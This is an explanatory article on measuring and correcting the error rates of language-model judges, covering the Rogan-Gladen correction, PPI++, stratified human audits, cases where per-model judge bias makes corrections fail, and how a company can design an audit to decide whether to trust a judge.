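Human assessors should mark answers without seeing the language model's labels. In the TREC comparison, assessors who saw GPT-4o's label first agreed with it 72 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who didn't. The two groups marked different requests, which may account for some of the difference, but some assessors probably just accepted GPT-4o's label.

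### Correcting the measured rate

Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of a system's statements as unsupported. An audit by people shows that it catches 80 percent of unsupported statements and wrongly flags 5 percent of supported ones. Let f be the share it flags, s the share of unsupported statements it catches, w the share of supported ones it wrongly flags, and u the true share of unsupported statements. Flags come from both kinds of statement, so:

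f = su + w(1 − u)

Solving for u gives the correction:

u = (f − w) / (s − w) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093

The true rate of unsupported statements is about 9.3 percent, or about 93 in 1,000. The judge correctly flags 75 of these, misses the other 18 or 19, and wrongly flags 45 supported statements, for a total of 120 flags.

With these error rates, the judge's raw figure overstates the share of unsupported statements when the true share is below 20 percent, which makes good systems look worse than they are. Above 20 percent it understates the share, so very bad systems look better than they are.

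Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add the uncertainty that comes from the audit. If the judge marks n statements, and the audit contains a unsupported and b supported ones, the standard error is roughly:

√[f(1 − f)/n + u²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − u)²w(1 − w)/b] / (s − w)

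If the judge marks 10,000 statements and the audit covers 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones, the 95 percent margin (1.96 standard errors) is plus or minus 5.3 points, so the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 percent. Having the judge mark more statements would hardly narrow this range. Nearly all the uncertainty is about how often the judge wrongly flags supported statements, and an audit of 100 can't distinguish well between 3 percent and 8 percent. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the audit between the two kinds of statement. Here, it gives about 157 supported and 43 unsupported statements, which reduces the margin to 4.5 points.

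But if people marked 200 random statements without a judge, the margin would be 4.0 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with this correction beats human marking alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on a set of people's preferences between chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

Other methods get more out of the same human work. One of them, PPI++, starts from the rate that people find in a random sample and adjusts it for how unusual the sample looks to the judge:

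estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's flags predict people's labels, and is about 0.6 in this example. If the judge flags 12 percent overall, and people find 8 percent unsupported in a sample where the judge flags 10 percent, the estimate is 0.08 + 0.6 × (0.12 − 0.10), or 9.2 percent.

An even simpler plan is for people to check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged statements. If the model flags 12 percent of all statements, and people find that 62 of the flagged ones and 2 of the unflagged ones they check are unsupported, the estimated share of unsupported statements is 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 9.2 percent.

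| Use of 200 human judgments | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| Correction with 100 supported and 100 unsupported statements | 5.3 points |
| Correction with 157 supported and 43 unsupported | 4.5 points |
| 200 random statements, no judge | 4.0 points |
| 200 random statements, with PPI++ | 3.0 points |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged statements | 2.8 points |

The last figure is only approximate, since it depends on finding about two errors among the unflagged statements.

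One advantage of the older correction is that the audit doesn't need the same mix of supported and unsupported statements as the test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) moved the share of right answers in the audit away from the test's share of about one half. The correction's average error stayed below 0.007, while a competing method was off by as much as 0.14.

### Where the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the tested system as in the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this is false and the correction increases the error. On biology questions from a standard exam, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared audit put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval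 entirely below zero.

The judge was bad at marking Gemma's answers and somewhat better at marking Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (here s − w), which was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, compared with 0.75 in the worked example. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies every mistake. Auditing each model separately with PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the real lead. When J is this low, the sensible response is to replace the judge.

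Researchers do apply audits from one setting to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an audit of 164 pairs to correct a judge's labels on 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. In some of those 65,704 pairs, the comments came from two human reviewers, but the audit included no such pairs. The paper assumes that the judge's error rates carry over to them, which it calls plausible but untested.

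No formula can correct the results of a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use that found no faults in a batch of conversations that contained some. The correction also fails, giving a negative fault rate, if the judge flags a smaller share of statements than the share of sound statements it is known to flag wrongly. In either case, people have to search the unflagged statements for faults the judge missed.

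### An audit that would justify trusting the judge

A company should audit the judge on real answers from its own library, separately for each system, to learn whether the judge is accurate enough for a particular decision. People should check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged statements per system, each from a different answer, because mistakes within one answer tend to occur together.

Two people should mark each statement in the sample without seeing the judge's label, the system's name or each other's marks, and a third should settle disagreements. They need the same documents and definition of support as the judge, including how to mark a total that depends on two invoices. At a minute per statement, the two readings take about 33 hours for five systems, compared with 750 hours to read every statement once.

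The judge is good enough if the corrected range leads to a clear decision. In the worked example, that range is about 6.5 to 12.1 percent. If the company accepts at most 5 percent unsupported statements, it can reject the system despite the judge's mistakes. If its limit is 8 percent, it needs a larger audit or a better judge.

Choosing between two systems takes more evidence, because both estimates are uncertain. With 200 audited statements each and rates near 9 percent, the margin on the difference is about 4 points. Halving that margin would take about 800 statements per system. If the systems are closer than that, the company may do better to choose based on cost or speed.

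The judge must meet a stricter standard if employees will see its verdicts on individual statements, because averaging doesn't correct individual verdicts. With the error rates in the example, 38 percent of the warnings would be false.

The company should repeat the audit when it changes the judge, the judge's instructions or an answering system, and when the library gains a new kind of document. A judge that reads typed invoices well may do badly on scanned ones. Between audits, the company can run the control items with every test. This takes little effort, and a sudden change in those items' marks is a sign that the old error rates no longer hold.
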